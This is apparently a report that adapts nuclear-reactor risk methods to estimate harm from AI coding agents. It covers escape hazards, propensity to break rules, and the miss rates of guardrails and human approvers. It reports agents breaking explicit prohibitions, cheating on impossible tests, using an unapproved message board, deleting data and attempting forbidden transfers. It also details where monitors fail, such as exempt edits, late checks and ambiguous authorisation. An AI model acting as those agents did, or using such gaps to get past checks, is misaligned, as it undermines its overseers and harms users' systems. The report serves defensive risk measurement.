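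If the hazards stay the same from one try to the next, the probability of an escape within K tries has a simple formula. Let h = s + g + e be the total chance that the run ends on any one try. The run reaches try number t with probability (1 − h)^(t−1), and then escapes with probability e. Adding this up over all K tries gives:

**P(escape within K tries) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]**

With one try, this reduces to e, the one-pass result. With unlimited tries it approaches e/h, the escape hazard's share of the total.

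Bouke's example compares two agents with a limit of ten tries and no safe stopping. On each try, the first agent has a 0.01 chance of completing the task and a 0.01 chance of escaping, while the second has a 0.10 chance of each. Both agents are as likely to escape as to finish, so with unlimited tries each would escape half the time. Within ten tries, however, the first escapes with probability 0.092 and the second with probability 0.446. To predict the risk, an analyst therefore needs to know how quickly runs end and how many tries the agent gets, as well as the ratio between finishing and escaping.

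Safe stopping matters most when the agent can't complete its task (s is zero). Suppose the escape hazard is 0.01 per try and the agent never stops. It has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 tries and is certain to escape given enough tries. If it also has a 0.04 chance of stopping safely on each try, the probability of escape stays at or below 20%, however many tries it gets. An automatic monitor that ends the run, which Bouke includes as a further hazard, would help in the same way, but a monitor that only records what happens would not.

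The formula also gives the maximum number of tries for a chosen level of risk. A company that tolerates a 5% chance of an escape could allow Bouke's slower agent five tries, since a sixth would raise the chance to 5.7%. Even one try by the faster agent would exceed the 5% limit. Auto mode's limits on refusals are a similar cap, but they count only blocked actions, so an analyst can't use them directly as K.

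To use the model in the agent tree, the analyst substitutes it for the middle of the formula:

**expected harm per year = sessions per year × opportunities per session × P(escape within K tries) × P(recovery fails)**

Recovery keeps its own term because Bouke's process ends with the first escape, before anyone has tried to restore the data.

Constant hazards are a strong assumption. An agent that has just received a refusal may become more cautious, or it may look for another route. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, nearly all uses of the administrator's password came after a refusal. Bouke generalizes the formula so that the hazards can differ at every try, but estimating them requires step-by-step records that few published evaluations include.

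Bouke warns that a and b each depend on both the agent and its environment. What an agent attempts depends on its tools, the feedback it gets and whether something has already blocked it, while whether the boundary fails depends partly on which action the agent chose. When the company restricts its agent's database account, for example, b should fall, but the extra refusals could lead the agent to try other accounts, which would raise a. In Kaya and colleagues' hidden-password task, agents tried to log in under guessed administrator names in 127 of 288 trials, and the databases refused every attempt. An analyst who multiplied a value of a measured before the restriction by a value of b measured after it could therefore get the wrong escape hazard.

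## Estimating how often opportunities arise and how often the agent acts

After drawing the agent tree, an analyst first estimates how many opportunities arise in a year and the agent's propensity to take them. A company can count opportunities in its own logs, but it usually has to estimate propensity from tests, since few companies want to wait for enough real attempts. Propensity varies a great deal with the task, the model and whether the agent still has its instructions in its context.

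### Updating an industry estimate with one plant's record

Suppose a nuclear plant has lost its grid connection once in 9.2 years. Its own record gives an estimate of 0.11 losses a year, but one event is too few for a reliable estimate. The rest of the industry has had many more losses, but at plants with different grids and weather. Reactor analysts use Bayes' rule to combine the two records. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the plant's loss frequency based on the industry's record. They then update it with the plant's own data to get the posterior.

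Kelly and Smith (2009), in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, work through this example. If losses arrive independently at a steady rate λ, the probability of x losses in t years follows a Poisson distribution, which is proportional to λ^x e^(−λt). For the prior they use a gamma distribution, which is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ). Its mean is α/β, and it carries about as much weight as a record of α events in β years. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

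λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) × λ^x e^(−λt) = λ^(α+x−1) e^(−(β+t)λ)

The product is another gamma distribution, so the analyst only has to add the plant's events to α and its years to β:

**estimated frequency = (α + x) / (β + t)**

The industry prior has α = 1.58 and β = 43.96 reactor-years, for a mean of 0.036 losses a year. Adding the plant's one event in 9.2 years gives 2.58 / 53.16, or 0.049 a year, with a 90% probability that the true frequency lies between 0.011 and 0.11. This estimate is a weighted average of the industry mean (83%) and the plant's own rate (17%), and the plant's weight will increase as its record grows.

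The choice of prior matters more for rarer events. One of the course's exercises uses a record of 2,276 reactor-years with no small leaks of reactor coolant. A prior with α = 0.1 and β = 100 gives an estimate of 0.1 / 2,376, or about 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for analysts who have little earlier information, has α = 0.5 and β = 0. With the same record, it gives 0.5 / 2,276, or about 22 in 100,000. When no events have been recorded, an analyst should show the result under more than one prior.

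### Counting opportunities in agent logs

The same arithmetic works for agents, with sessions in place of years. In the database example, suppose a reviewer reads 400 randomly chosen sessions and finds 14 opportunities to delete production records. Other teams in the company have averaged about 2 opportunities per 100 sessions, with wide variation, so the analyst uses a prior with α = 2 and β = 100. The estimate is 16 / 500, or 0.032 opportunities per session, with a 90% interval from 0.020 to 0.046. If the company runs 50,000 sessions a year, it should expect about 1,600 opportunities, probably between 1,000 and 2,300.

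Here the team's own record has 80% of the weight. Opportunities are common enough that a few days of reading can provide enough data to outweigh the prior, while decades of data from a single reactor might not. The difficulty is recognising them. If the reviewer overlooked a third of the opportunities, the true count in the sample was about 21, and changing the prior would not correct the error. A second reviewer could read some of the same sessions to estimate roughly how many the first one missed.

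The sample also has to be random. Sampling only the sessions that a guardrail flagged would leave out the opportunities that the agent passed up. Opportunities tend to cluster. If a single database migration produced eight of the 14, those eight were not independent, and the interval above is too narrow. One remedy is to sample sessions from many teams and weeks, count those with at least one opportunity, and measure propensity per session as well.

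Incident reports can't replace this work. Bouke audited 22 reports of agents exceeding their approved limits and found that they omitted both the number of attempts before the successful one and the number the environment blocked. A report written after an accident also leaves out the sessions in which the agent had the same opportunity and did nothing.

### A test in which the agent never acts

Suppose the company gives its agent 300 independent test opportunities and the agent never attempts the deletion. Its propensity could still be above zero, because an agent with a propensity of 0.1% has about a 75% chance of making no attempts in 300 opportunities.

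If the propensity is p, the chance of no attempts is (1 − p)^300. The analyst looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, because any higher propensity would have produced at least one attempt more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound after n trials without an attempt is close to 3/n (the "rule of three"). One attempt in the 300 trials would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

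With 1,600 opportunities a year, a bound of 1% still allows up to 16 attempts a year. To lower the bound to one attempt a year, the company would need about 4,800 test opportunities with no attempts, three times the number of opportunities that arise in a year. The number of tests required soon becomes impractical for very small propensities.

The upper bound is also the wrong best estimate to use in the tree, because multiplying upper bounds at every branch would make the result far too pessimistic. For a best estimate, the analyst can describe uncertainty about the probability with a beta distribution, just as a gamma distribution describes uncertainty about a rate. A beta distribution with parameters a and b has mean a / (a + b). The analyst updates it by increasing a by the number of attempts and b by the number of opportunities without an attempt. Starting from a flat prior (a = b =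 1), 300 trials without an attempt give a mean of 1/302, or 0.33%. Starting from the Jeffreys prior for a probability (a = b = 0.5), they give 0.17%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but test designers often run each task several times. Three hundred runs might be 30 tasks run ten times each. If the agent does the same thing every time it runs a given task, the company has only 30 independent results, and the bound is close to 10%.

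### Matching the tests to the work

Multiplying opportunities by propensity only makes sense if the test opportunities resemble the ones in the logs. Real opportunities come in several types, and the agent may have a different propensity for each. If there are N₁ opportunities a year of the first type, with propensity p₁, and so on, then:

**attempts per year = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃ + …**

An analyst can replace this sum with total opportunities times average propensity only if the test contained the opportunity types in the same proportions as the real work. Otherwise the average is weighted by the mix of tasks the test designer chose.

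An experiment from the Chinese technology company Tencent shows how large the differences between types can be. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran agents in simulated workplaces where each task came with rules and a permitted way to finish. They varied how much pressure the agent was under to finish, whether it still had the rules in view, and whether a forbidden action was available. They ran five models five times on each of six tasks under all eight combinations of these conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. Combining the high-pressure and low-pressure runs leaves four groups of 300. The percentages are the share of runs in which a forbidden action took effect, which the researchers call loss of control.

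| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the rules | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros are not evidence about propensity, because an action that isn't available can't take effect, so it would be a mistake to apply the rule of three to them. The right-hand column measures propensity, since the forbidden action succeeded in the simulation whenever the agent chose it.

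An agent can lose its rules during ordinary use. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software around it replaces earlier material with a summary, which may keep the goal but omit the prohibitions. Ying and colleagues compared summaries with and without the rules on four tasks. They found no violations in 100 runs when the summary kept the rules, and violations in 87% of runs when it omitted them.

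The 9.33% is a poor guide to any single task. It represents 28 of 300 runs, and the published breakdown implies that all 28 came from one task, "artifact recovery", in which the forbidden action was to reach an outside service. That task produced 78 violations, but only 50 of its runs had both missing rules and an available forbidden action, so at least 28 violations must have happened with the rules in view. When the rules were in view and the forbidden action was available, the agents therefore broke the rules in 28 of 50 runs (56%) on artifact recovery and in none of the 250 runs on the other five tasks. Results on artifact recovery also varied by model. Two models never broke the rules when they had them, and two others broke them in all ten of their runs.

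The researchers then tested the models on ten new tasks, with the rules in view and the forbidden action available, and again found no violations in 250 runs. Someone who had seen only those results could have concluded from the rule of three that the propensity was below 1.2%, which would have been too low by a factor of nearly 50 for artifact recovery.

Two of the sixteen tasks resemble the database example, because the forbidden action was to delete data permanently. The agents did this in none of 75 runs when they could see the rules, and in 19 of 75 (25%) when the rules were missing. An analyst could treat these as two types of opportunity and check the logs for how often the agent has lost its rules. If the rules were missing in 10% of opportunities, those alone would contribute 2.5 percentage points to the average propensity. The contribution from the other 90% is uncertain, since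 75 runs without a deletion only put the propensity below about 4%.

Pressure had a smaller effect. When the rules were missing and the action was available, high pressure raised the overall rate from 49% to 61%, though it slightly lowered the rate for one model.

### Wording, tools and impossible tasks

The way a user phrases a request can also change the propensity. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older open models in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000. Llama 3.1 attempted or completed prohibited transfers in 63% of cases when the request was plain, 85% when it was ambiguous, and 12% when it described an emergency. For Mistral 7B the figures were 0%, 76% and 18%. Compared with the plain request, the emergency wording lowered Llama's rate and raised Mistral's, so an analyst can't assume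 that a result for one model holds for another.

When Llama 3.1 had no tools and could only reply in text, it never recommended a prohibited transfer. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does when given the opportunity.

Agents also seem more likely to break rules when they have no permitted way to succeed. In one benchmark that Bouke cites, the tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, but in only 9% when it could flag the task for a person. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message board to discuss their test tasks. Bouke calculates that a task no model had solved was 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one a model had solved. A company that tests agents only on solvable tasks may therefore underestimate their propensity to break rules if they sometimes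 face unsolvable ones.

### What attempts and effects reveal about the barrier

Studies that count both attempts and effects could in principle provide both the propensity and the barrier's failure rate, but only if both counts come from the same runs.

Bouke treats the rates of 82% attempted and 41% effected, mentioned earlier, as a pair of this kind. They come from the simulated bank, where Yu and colleagues counted attempts in a setting that blocked every prohibited transfer and effects in a separate setting that allowed them all, so neither setting had a barrier that stopped half the attempts. The gap may come from how they counted. They ran 50 scenarios for each type of request in each setting but reported these two rates on a base of 100, which suggests that they pooled the settings. If so, the 41% could be 41 violations in the 50 runs that allowed them, which is 82%, the same as the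 attempt rate. Either way, the two figures don't give a barrier's failure rate.

*LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (Ivanov, 2025) counted both attempts and successes in the same runs. OpenAI's o4-mini faced an impossible task in 25 runs, with 23 attempts and 3 successes. The resulting 13% success rate does not depend only on the barrier either, because agents sometimes gave up voluntarily after they had started. The same barrier might have failed more often against a more persistent agent. The numbers are also small. Another OpenAI model, o3, made attempts in 4 runs and succeeded in 2.

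Only 23 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit distinguished a blocked attempt from one that took effect. A count of zero effects may reveal little about how often agents try. Bouke discusses an experiment that found no unauthorized tool calls in 840 runs. By the rule of three, that would put the rate below 0.4%, but on Bouke's reading the test software blocked the prohibited tools, so no violation could have appeared even if the agents tried to use them.

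### Using expert judgement where counts are missing

For some harmful actions, a company will have neither log counts nor relevant tests. Reactor analysts without such data ask experts for estimates, and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has adapted this practice to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate how much damage people could do with the help of AI models, mainly through cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

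The experts estimate each quantity alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those extremes. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. To test the review process, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and can't show that the unaltered estimates were right.

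Dividing a scenario into small steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But it also commits every expert to one particular path, while an expert who judges a whole stage can consider paths that nobody wrote down.

Several parts of the method change when the harm comes from an agent's own actions. There are no attackers to count, so opportunities take the place of attackers and attempts per attacker, and the analyst needs to add propensity. Murray and colleagues also begin with the risk in the absence of AI and ask how much a model adds to it, but they note that for loss of control there is no such baseline. (For an accidental deletion, a company could still use its human developers' record as a comparison.)

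The largest change concerns benchmarks. Murray and colleagues ask experts questions of the form "if a model could solve this task, how likely is this step of the attack to succeed?" That makes sense for misuse, where an attacker who already has a motive uses the model for its skill. A skill benchmark can indicate whether an agent could delete a database, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would try. Ivanov found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often.

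Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each estimate and combine them using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution for the result. In the database example, suppose the experts' view of the propensity is represented by a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 199. Its mean is 0.5%, and 90% of it lies between 0.03% and 1.5%. Combining it with the estimate of 1,600 opportunities a year gives a mean of 8 attempts a year, with a 90% range from about 0.4 to 25.

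If the company then runs 300 relevant and independent tests and sees no attempts, the analyst adds 300 to b. This lowers the mean propensity to 0.2% and the forecast to about 3 attempts a year, with a range from 0.15 to 10. Most of the uncertainty still comes from the propensity, because its plausible values differ by a factor of more than 50, compared with a factor of about two for the number of opportunities. The company would therefore learn more from running more tests than from reading more logs.

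## Estimating how often guardrails and human reviewers fail

The company in the database example now expects about 3 attempts a year to delete production records. To forecast harm from this, the analyst needs each barrier's probability of failure on demand, which is the share of cases needing the barrier in which it doesn't stop the harm. Engineers can often learn what a database account may do by reading its settings, but a guardrail or a human reviewer judges each action afresh, so the analyst has to rely on tests. In published tests of one guardrail, Claude Code's auto mode, miss rates ranged from about 6% to 81%. In a large test of people answering approval prompts, the miss rate was 86%.

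### Four ways to fail

A guardrail or human reviewer stops a dangerous action only if the action reaches them, their verdict is correct and arrives in time, and nobody overrules it.

| What goes wrong | Guardrail | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | The check exempts this kind of action | The user has switched approval prompts off |
| Consulted but wrong | The classifier allows a deletion that the user never asked for | The reviewer approves the deletion |
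| Right but too late | The warning comes after the command has run | The reviewer objects after the command has run |
| Right but overridden | The user turns the guardrail off and runs the command | A colleague approves what the reviewer refused |

The earlier guardrail formula covered the first two failures, with c as the share of dangerous actions that reach the barrier and m as its miss rate on those. Write t for the share of correct verdicts that come too late, and v for the share of timely, correct verdicts that somebody overrides. Then:

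**P(barrier fails) = 1 − c × (1 − m) × (1 − t) × (1 − v)**

Suppose 90% of dangerous actions reach a guardrail, it misses 15% of those, 2% of its correct detections come too late, and users override 5% of the rest. The probability that a dangerous action is not stopped is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 29%, almost twice the guardrail's miss rate.

Most published tests measure only m. For human review, the share of actions that nobody looks at may be large. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. About half of command-line users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules so that the classifier sees the commands they would have allowed, though Anthropic admits that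 its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but scripted runs still start in manual mode. An analyst therefore has to find out which mode each group of sessions uses before estimating c.

A verdict is late when the check runs after the action. In auto mode, an agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, and the classifier reviews everything the second agent did once that agent reports back. If the classifier finds a problem then, it attaches a warning, but any harmful command it missed earlier has already run.

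*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called YoloFS, which shows an agent what each command changed and lets the agent undo it. The agent undid changes in 66 of 102 tasks with a hidden danger, but 35% of the 102 still ended in harm. On a second set of 682 tasks, YoloFS did no better than having no approval step (21.2% of tasks ended in harm, against 19.7%). Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it out.

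There seem to be no published figures for overrides. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand. If a guardrail passes an alert to a person who wrongly approves the action, the analyst could classify the error as an overridden guardrail or a failed review, but should include it in only one branch of the tree to avoid counting it twice.

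### Why a miss rate needs a list of actions

A guardrail's miss rate is the fraction of a particular set of dangerous actions that it fails to catch. The same guardrail can have a very different miss rate on another set.

A routine clean-up command might delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file it refers to. Wu and colleagues gave each of their 102 dangerous tasks a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code behind it. A guardrail that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart. One guardrail in the study blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and in 8.8% of the twins, so blocking commands at random at the same rate would have worked as well.

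The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the approving model what changed. With this evidence, the model blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1% of the twins. Without it, the same model blocked 62% of the twins. A test using only commands with obviously dangerous wording would not have revealed this weakness.

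They also ran auto mode, with a substitute classifier from OpenAI in place of Anthropic's. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the 682 tasks and 62.7% of the 102 with hidden dangers. With no approval step, the rates were 19.7% and 71.6%. The comparison is rough, since those runs used different software around the agent, but it suggests that auto mode's design prevented about a quarter of the harm on the first set and an eighth on the second. The auto mode percentages are not miss rates, because they also depend on how often the agent attempted something harmful, and they don't describe the product Anthropic ships.

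### Measurements of auto mode

Anthropic has published several miss rates for the guardrail it ships. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of that guardrail on deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Who ran it | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions | Anthropic | 17% |
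| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| 142 unsafe actions on ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% |
| The 91 of those 142 that reached the classifier | Ji and colleagues | 70% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, one for each of 1,053 testers | Anthropic | 11% |

The 17% miss rate was measured on the actions closest to ordinary work, but it rests on only about 9 misses in 52 actions. The 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be half the reported figure or nearly double it. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 220 dangerous actions. These are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt one in a real session and somebody has to notice. Anthropic took its 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions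 that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The generated examples of data leaks seldom leave doubt about whether the user agreed, which may be why the classifier missed fewer of them.

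The classifier's two stages also affect the figure. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks those flags. On the 52 real actions, the first stage alone missed 6.6%. The second stage let through another tenth of the dangerous actions, but it cut the false-alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. Anthropic chose to accept more misses so that the guardrail would interrupt harmless work far less often. Another company could use the same model but accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous actions.

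Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered, and there were similar items nearby that belonged to other people or projects. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81% (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

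The classifier never checked 51 of the 142 unsafe actions, because they were edits to project files, which auto mode exempts. It checked the other 91 and missed 64. In the formula, c is 91/142, or 64%, and m is 64/91, or 70%, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.64 × 0.30, or 81%. A perfect classifier would still have left the 51 exempt edits unblocked, which is 36% of the unsafe actions.

Even the 70% is about four times Anthropic's 17%. The most likely reason is that Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, so the classifier had to work out exactly which ones the user meant. It doesn't see the results of the agent's earlier commands, and it often needed those results to tell whose job or file the agent was about to remove. The researchers call their test a stress test and warn against applying the result to everyday use. They also describe the 17% as a rate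 on production traffic, but it came from the 52 selected actions. Only Anthropic's false-alarm figure came from ordinary traffic.

The safety labels are fairly reliable. A language model judged whether each action was safe, and a human who checked 50 of the judgements agreed with 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would only lower the overall miss rate to 79.6%.

The 11% miss rate comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study, which compared auto mode with human reviewers. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. If those commands were all different, the interval is 9% to 13%, but Anthropic doesn't report how many were, and repeats would make that interval too narrow. The commands were also designed to be clearly dangerous. Since 11% lies within the earlier test's range of 9% to 30%, the two results don't establish that auto mode had improved.

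Better evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's work with the British AI safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the first round of testing, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but failed to catch about 2% of those the old version had caught. An analyst should therefore record the guardrail's version next to its miss rate and repeat the test when the version changes.

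Another of Anthropic's results is weak evidence about the guardrail. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. But with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 runs, so almost no attacks would have succeeded even without the guardrail. The test is good evidence that these models seldom obeyed those particular instructions, which bears on propensity.

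The company in the database example has the same problem. Its agent attempted no deletions in 300 tests, so those tests gave the guardrail no dangerous commands to judge. The company will need to write some deletions itself, based on past incidents and the vague requests its developers make, and run them past the guardrail on a copy of the system. Until then, the analyst might use a failure rate of 17% for ordinary overstepping and 70% for vague clean-up requests, and check whether the choice affects the decision.

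### False alarms and the reviewer's workload

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous and f the false-alarm rate. Then:

**harmless alerts per dangerous alert = f × (1 − d) / [(1 − m) × d]**

In 10,000 actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces about 40 harmless alerts. If one of those actions is dangerous and the guardrail catches 83% of dangerous actions, a reviewer sees on average 48 harmless alerts for each dangerous one. The table gives the ratio for other values of d and for auto mode's first stage alone.

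| Share of actions that are dangerous | Full guardrail (0.4% false alarms) | First stage alone (8.5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 910 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 480 | 9,100 |

If each of the company's 50,000 sessions a year involves 100 tool calls, the guardrail would check 5 million calls and raise about 20,000 false alarms a year, or 55 a day. If the three expected deletion attempts were the only dangerous actions, it would catch between two and three of them on average, and a reviewer would see about 8,000 false alarms for each attempt caught.

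Like the miss rate, the false-alarm rate depends on the kind of work. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked, or 32%, which is 80 times Anthropic's figure. When the requests concerned production systems or other shared resources, auto mode missed fewer unsafe actions (75%, down from 88%) but blocked far more of the safe ones (35%, up from 9%). The ratio of harmless to dangerous alerts was still below one because more than half of the agent's actions were unsafe, and it is likely to be higher in ordinary use.

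Because auto mode returns refusals to the agent, most false alarms never reach a person. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 checked actions on average to reach the limit of twenty refusals, and three false alarms in a row would be very rare unless they had a common cause. This saves people's time, but it also means that nobody reviews the correct refusals.

A count of blocked actions is also weak evidence that a guardrail is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that auto mode "is doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would produce that percentage if a typical session contained 26 checked actions, because 1 − 0.996²⁶ is about 10%. Somebody would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

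### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's study examined the same question for human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

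Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, so their miss rate was 86.4%, with an interval from about 84% to 88%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Anthropic also counted how often the testers and the classifier missed the same command, which matters when a company relies on both.

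Anthropic paid for the study and published it when it made auto mode the default, a decision the result supports. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them, and they may have assumed the test environment was safe. Developers whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Other features of the study probably made the testers' task easier than real reviewing. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, while an agent's mistakes often look like sensible steps. It is hard to say which effects are larger.

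The decline over a session may have occurred because testers stopped reading as the prompts piled up. Another possible cause is that the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, so the later group contained more careless people from the start. Randomizing the position of the dangerous command would not fully solve this second problem if some testers never reached the later positions. In either case, an analyst who wants a miss rate for long sessions should use a figure closer to 95% than to 86%.

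These figures cover only prompts that people saw. If a quarter of dangerous commands arise in sessions with prompts switched off, and reviewers catch 13.6% of the rest, as the testers did, human review fails with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.136, or about 90%.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier engineering post. This is much weaker evidence of carelessness than the tester study, because good reviewers should also approve most prompts if nearly all of them are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful reviewer might refuse that one, plus 29 others for ordinary reasons such as preferring a different approach, while a careless reviewer might refuse 30 at random and have a 97% chance of approving the dangerous one. Both would approve 97% of the prompts.

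The 3% refusal rate is more useful as a baseline. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, over four times as often as users refuse prompts in general, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts they refused it about 5% of the time, which is close to the rate expected from people who had stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the testers and the ordinary users were different people doing different work. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they can be critical when a decision is infrequent and seems to matter.

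Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the tester study, though people may choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages can't be used as miss rates in the event tree, because they cover only flagged sessions and nobody counted the dangerous actions that each barrier stopped.

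Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is compatible with the tester study if people pay more attention when reviewing one important change than when answering their fiftieth prompt of the day. The study didn't test reviews of single important changes, so an analyst needs separate evidence to assign them a lower miss rate.

### Human error in reactors and cockpits

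Reactor analysts also needed error rates for people, since operators start pumps, open valves and check each other's work. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) provided them. It was a draft for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the final version in 1983 as NUREG/CR-1278. The handbook's technique for human error-rate prediction (THERP) was the first human reliability method to be widely used.

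An analyst using THERP divides a task into steps and lists the ways a person could get each one wrong. The analyst assigns each error a basic probability from tables, plant records or expert judgement, then adjusts it for conditions such as stress or poor instructions. The analyst then includes opportunities for someone to notice and correct the error, and multiplies the probabilities along each path through an event tree.

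In one worked example, workers must connect emergency ventilation to tanks of radioactive waste after an earthquake. The probability that the first worker connects it wrongly is 0.003. A second worker then fails to notice with probability 0.5, as does the tank operator who verifies the connection, and someone reading the flow gauge fails to notice with probability 0.15. The probability that the mistake is made and survives all three checks is 0.003 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 1 in 9,000.

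In the example, people are much less reliable at noticing a colleague's mistake than at doing their own job correctly. Approving an agent's command is a check on someone else's work. An analyst who used 0.003 for an approval prompt would assume a miss rate almost 300 times lower than the testers', and even 0.5 would be optimistic. THERP also has formulas for how one person's failure raises the chance that the next person will fail.

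THERP's numbers are uncertain, and analysts have reached very different results for the same task. In the ventilation example, the probability of misdiagnosing the situation is 0.0006 with an error factor of 30, so the plausible range runs from 0.00002 to 0.018. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later developed IDHEAS, partly to reduce this disagreement. IDHEAS takes its error probabilities from a structured panel of experts and separately models whether operators have enough time, so it treats acting too late as a failure in its own right. NRC staff have also searched the research literature for measured human error rates. Despite its limits, the tester study is a direct measurement on a thousand people, a kind of data that reactor analysts have seldom had for rare emergencies.

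The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of assuming a human response without testing it under realistic conditions. The airplane had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended MCAS activation and respond correctly. In October 2018 and March 2019, unintended activations preceded two crashes that killed everyone on board.

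The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019 while both crashes were still under investigation. The pilots had not responded as the assessment assumed. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews had faced multiple alarms and alerts at once. These added to the pilots' workload and did not prompt them to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Aerospace America reported that Boeing had not originally tested how pilots would respond to all the alerts together.

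Federal guidance had allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about how pilots would respond, without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB called for better ways to validate those assumptions. In an event tree, a failure rate for pilots facing one clear problem would be too low for a branch where they face several alerts.

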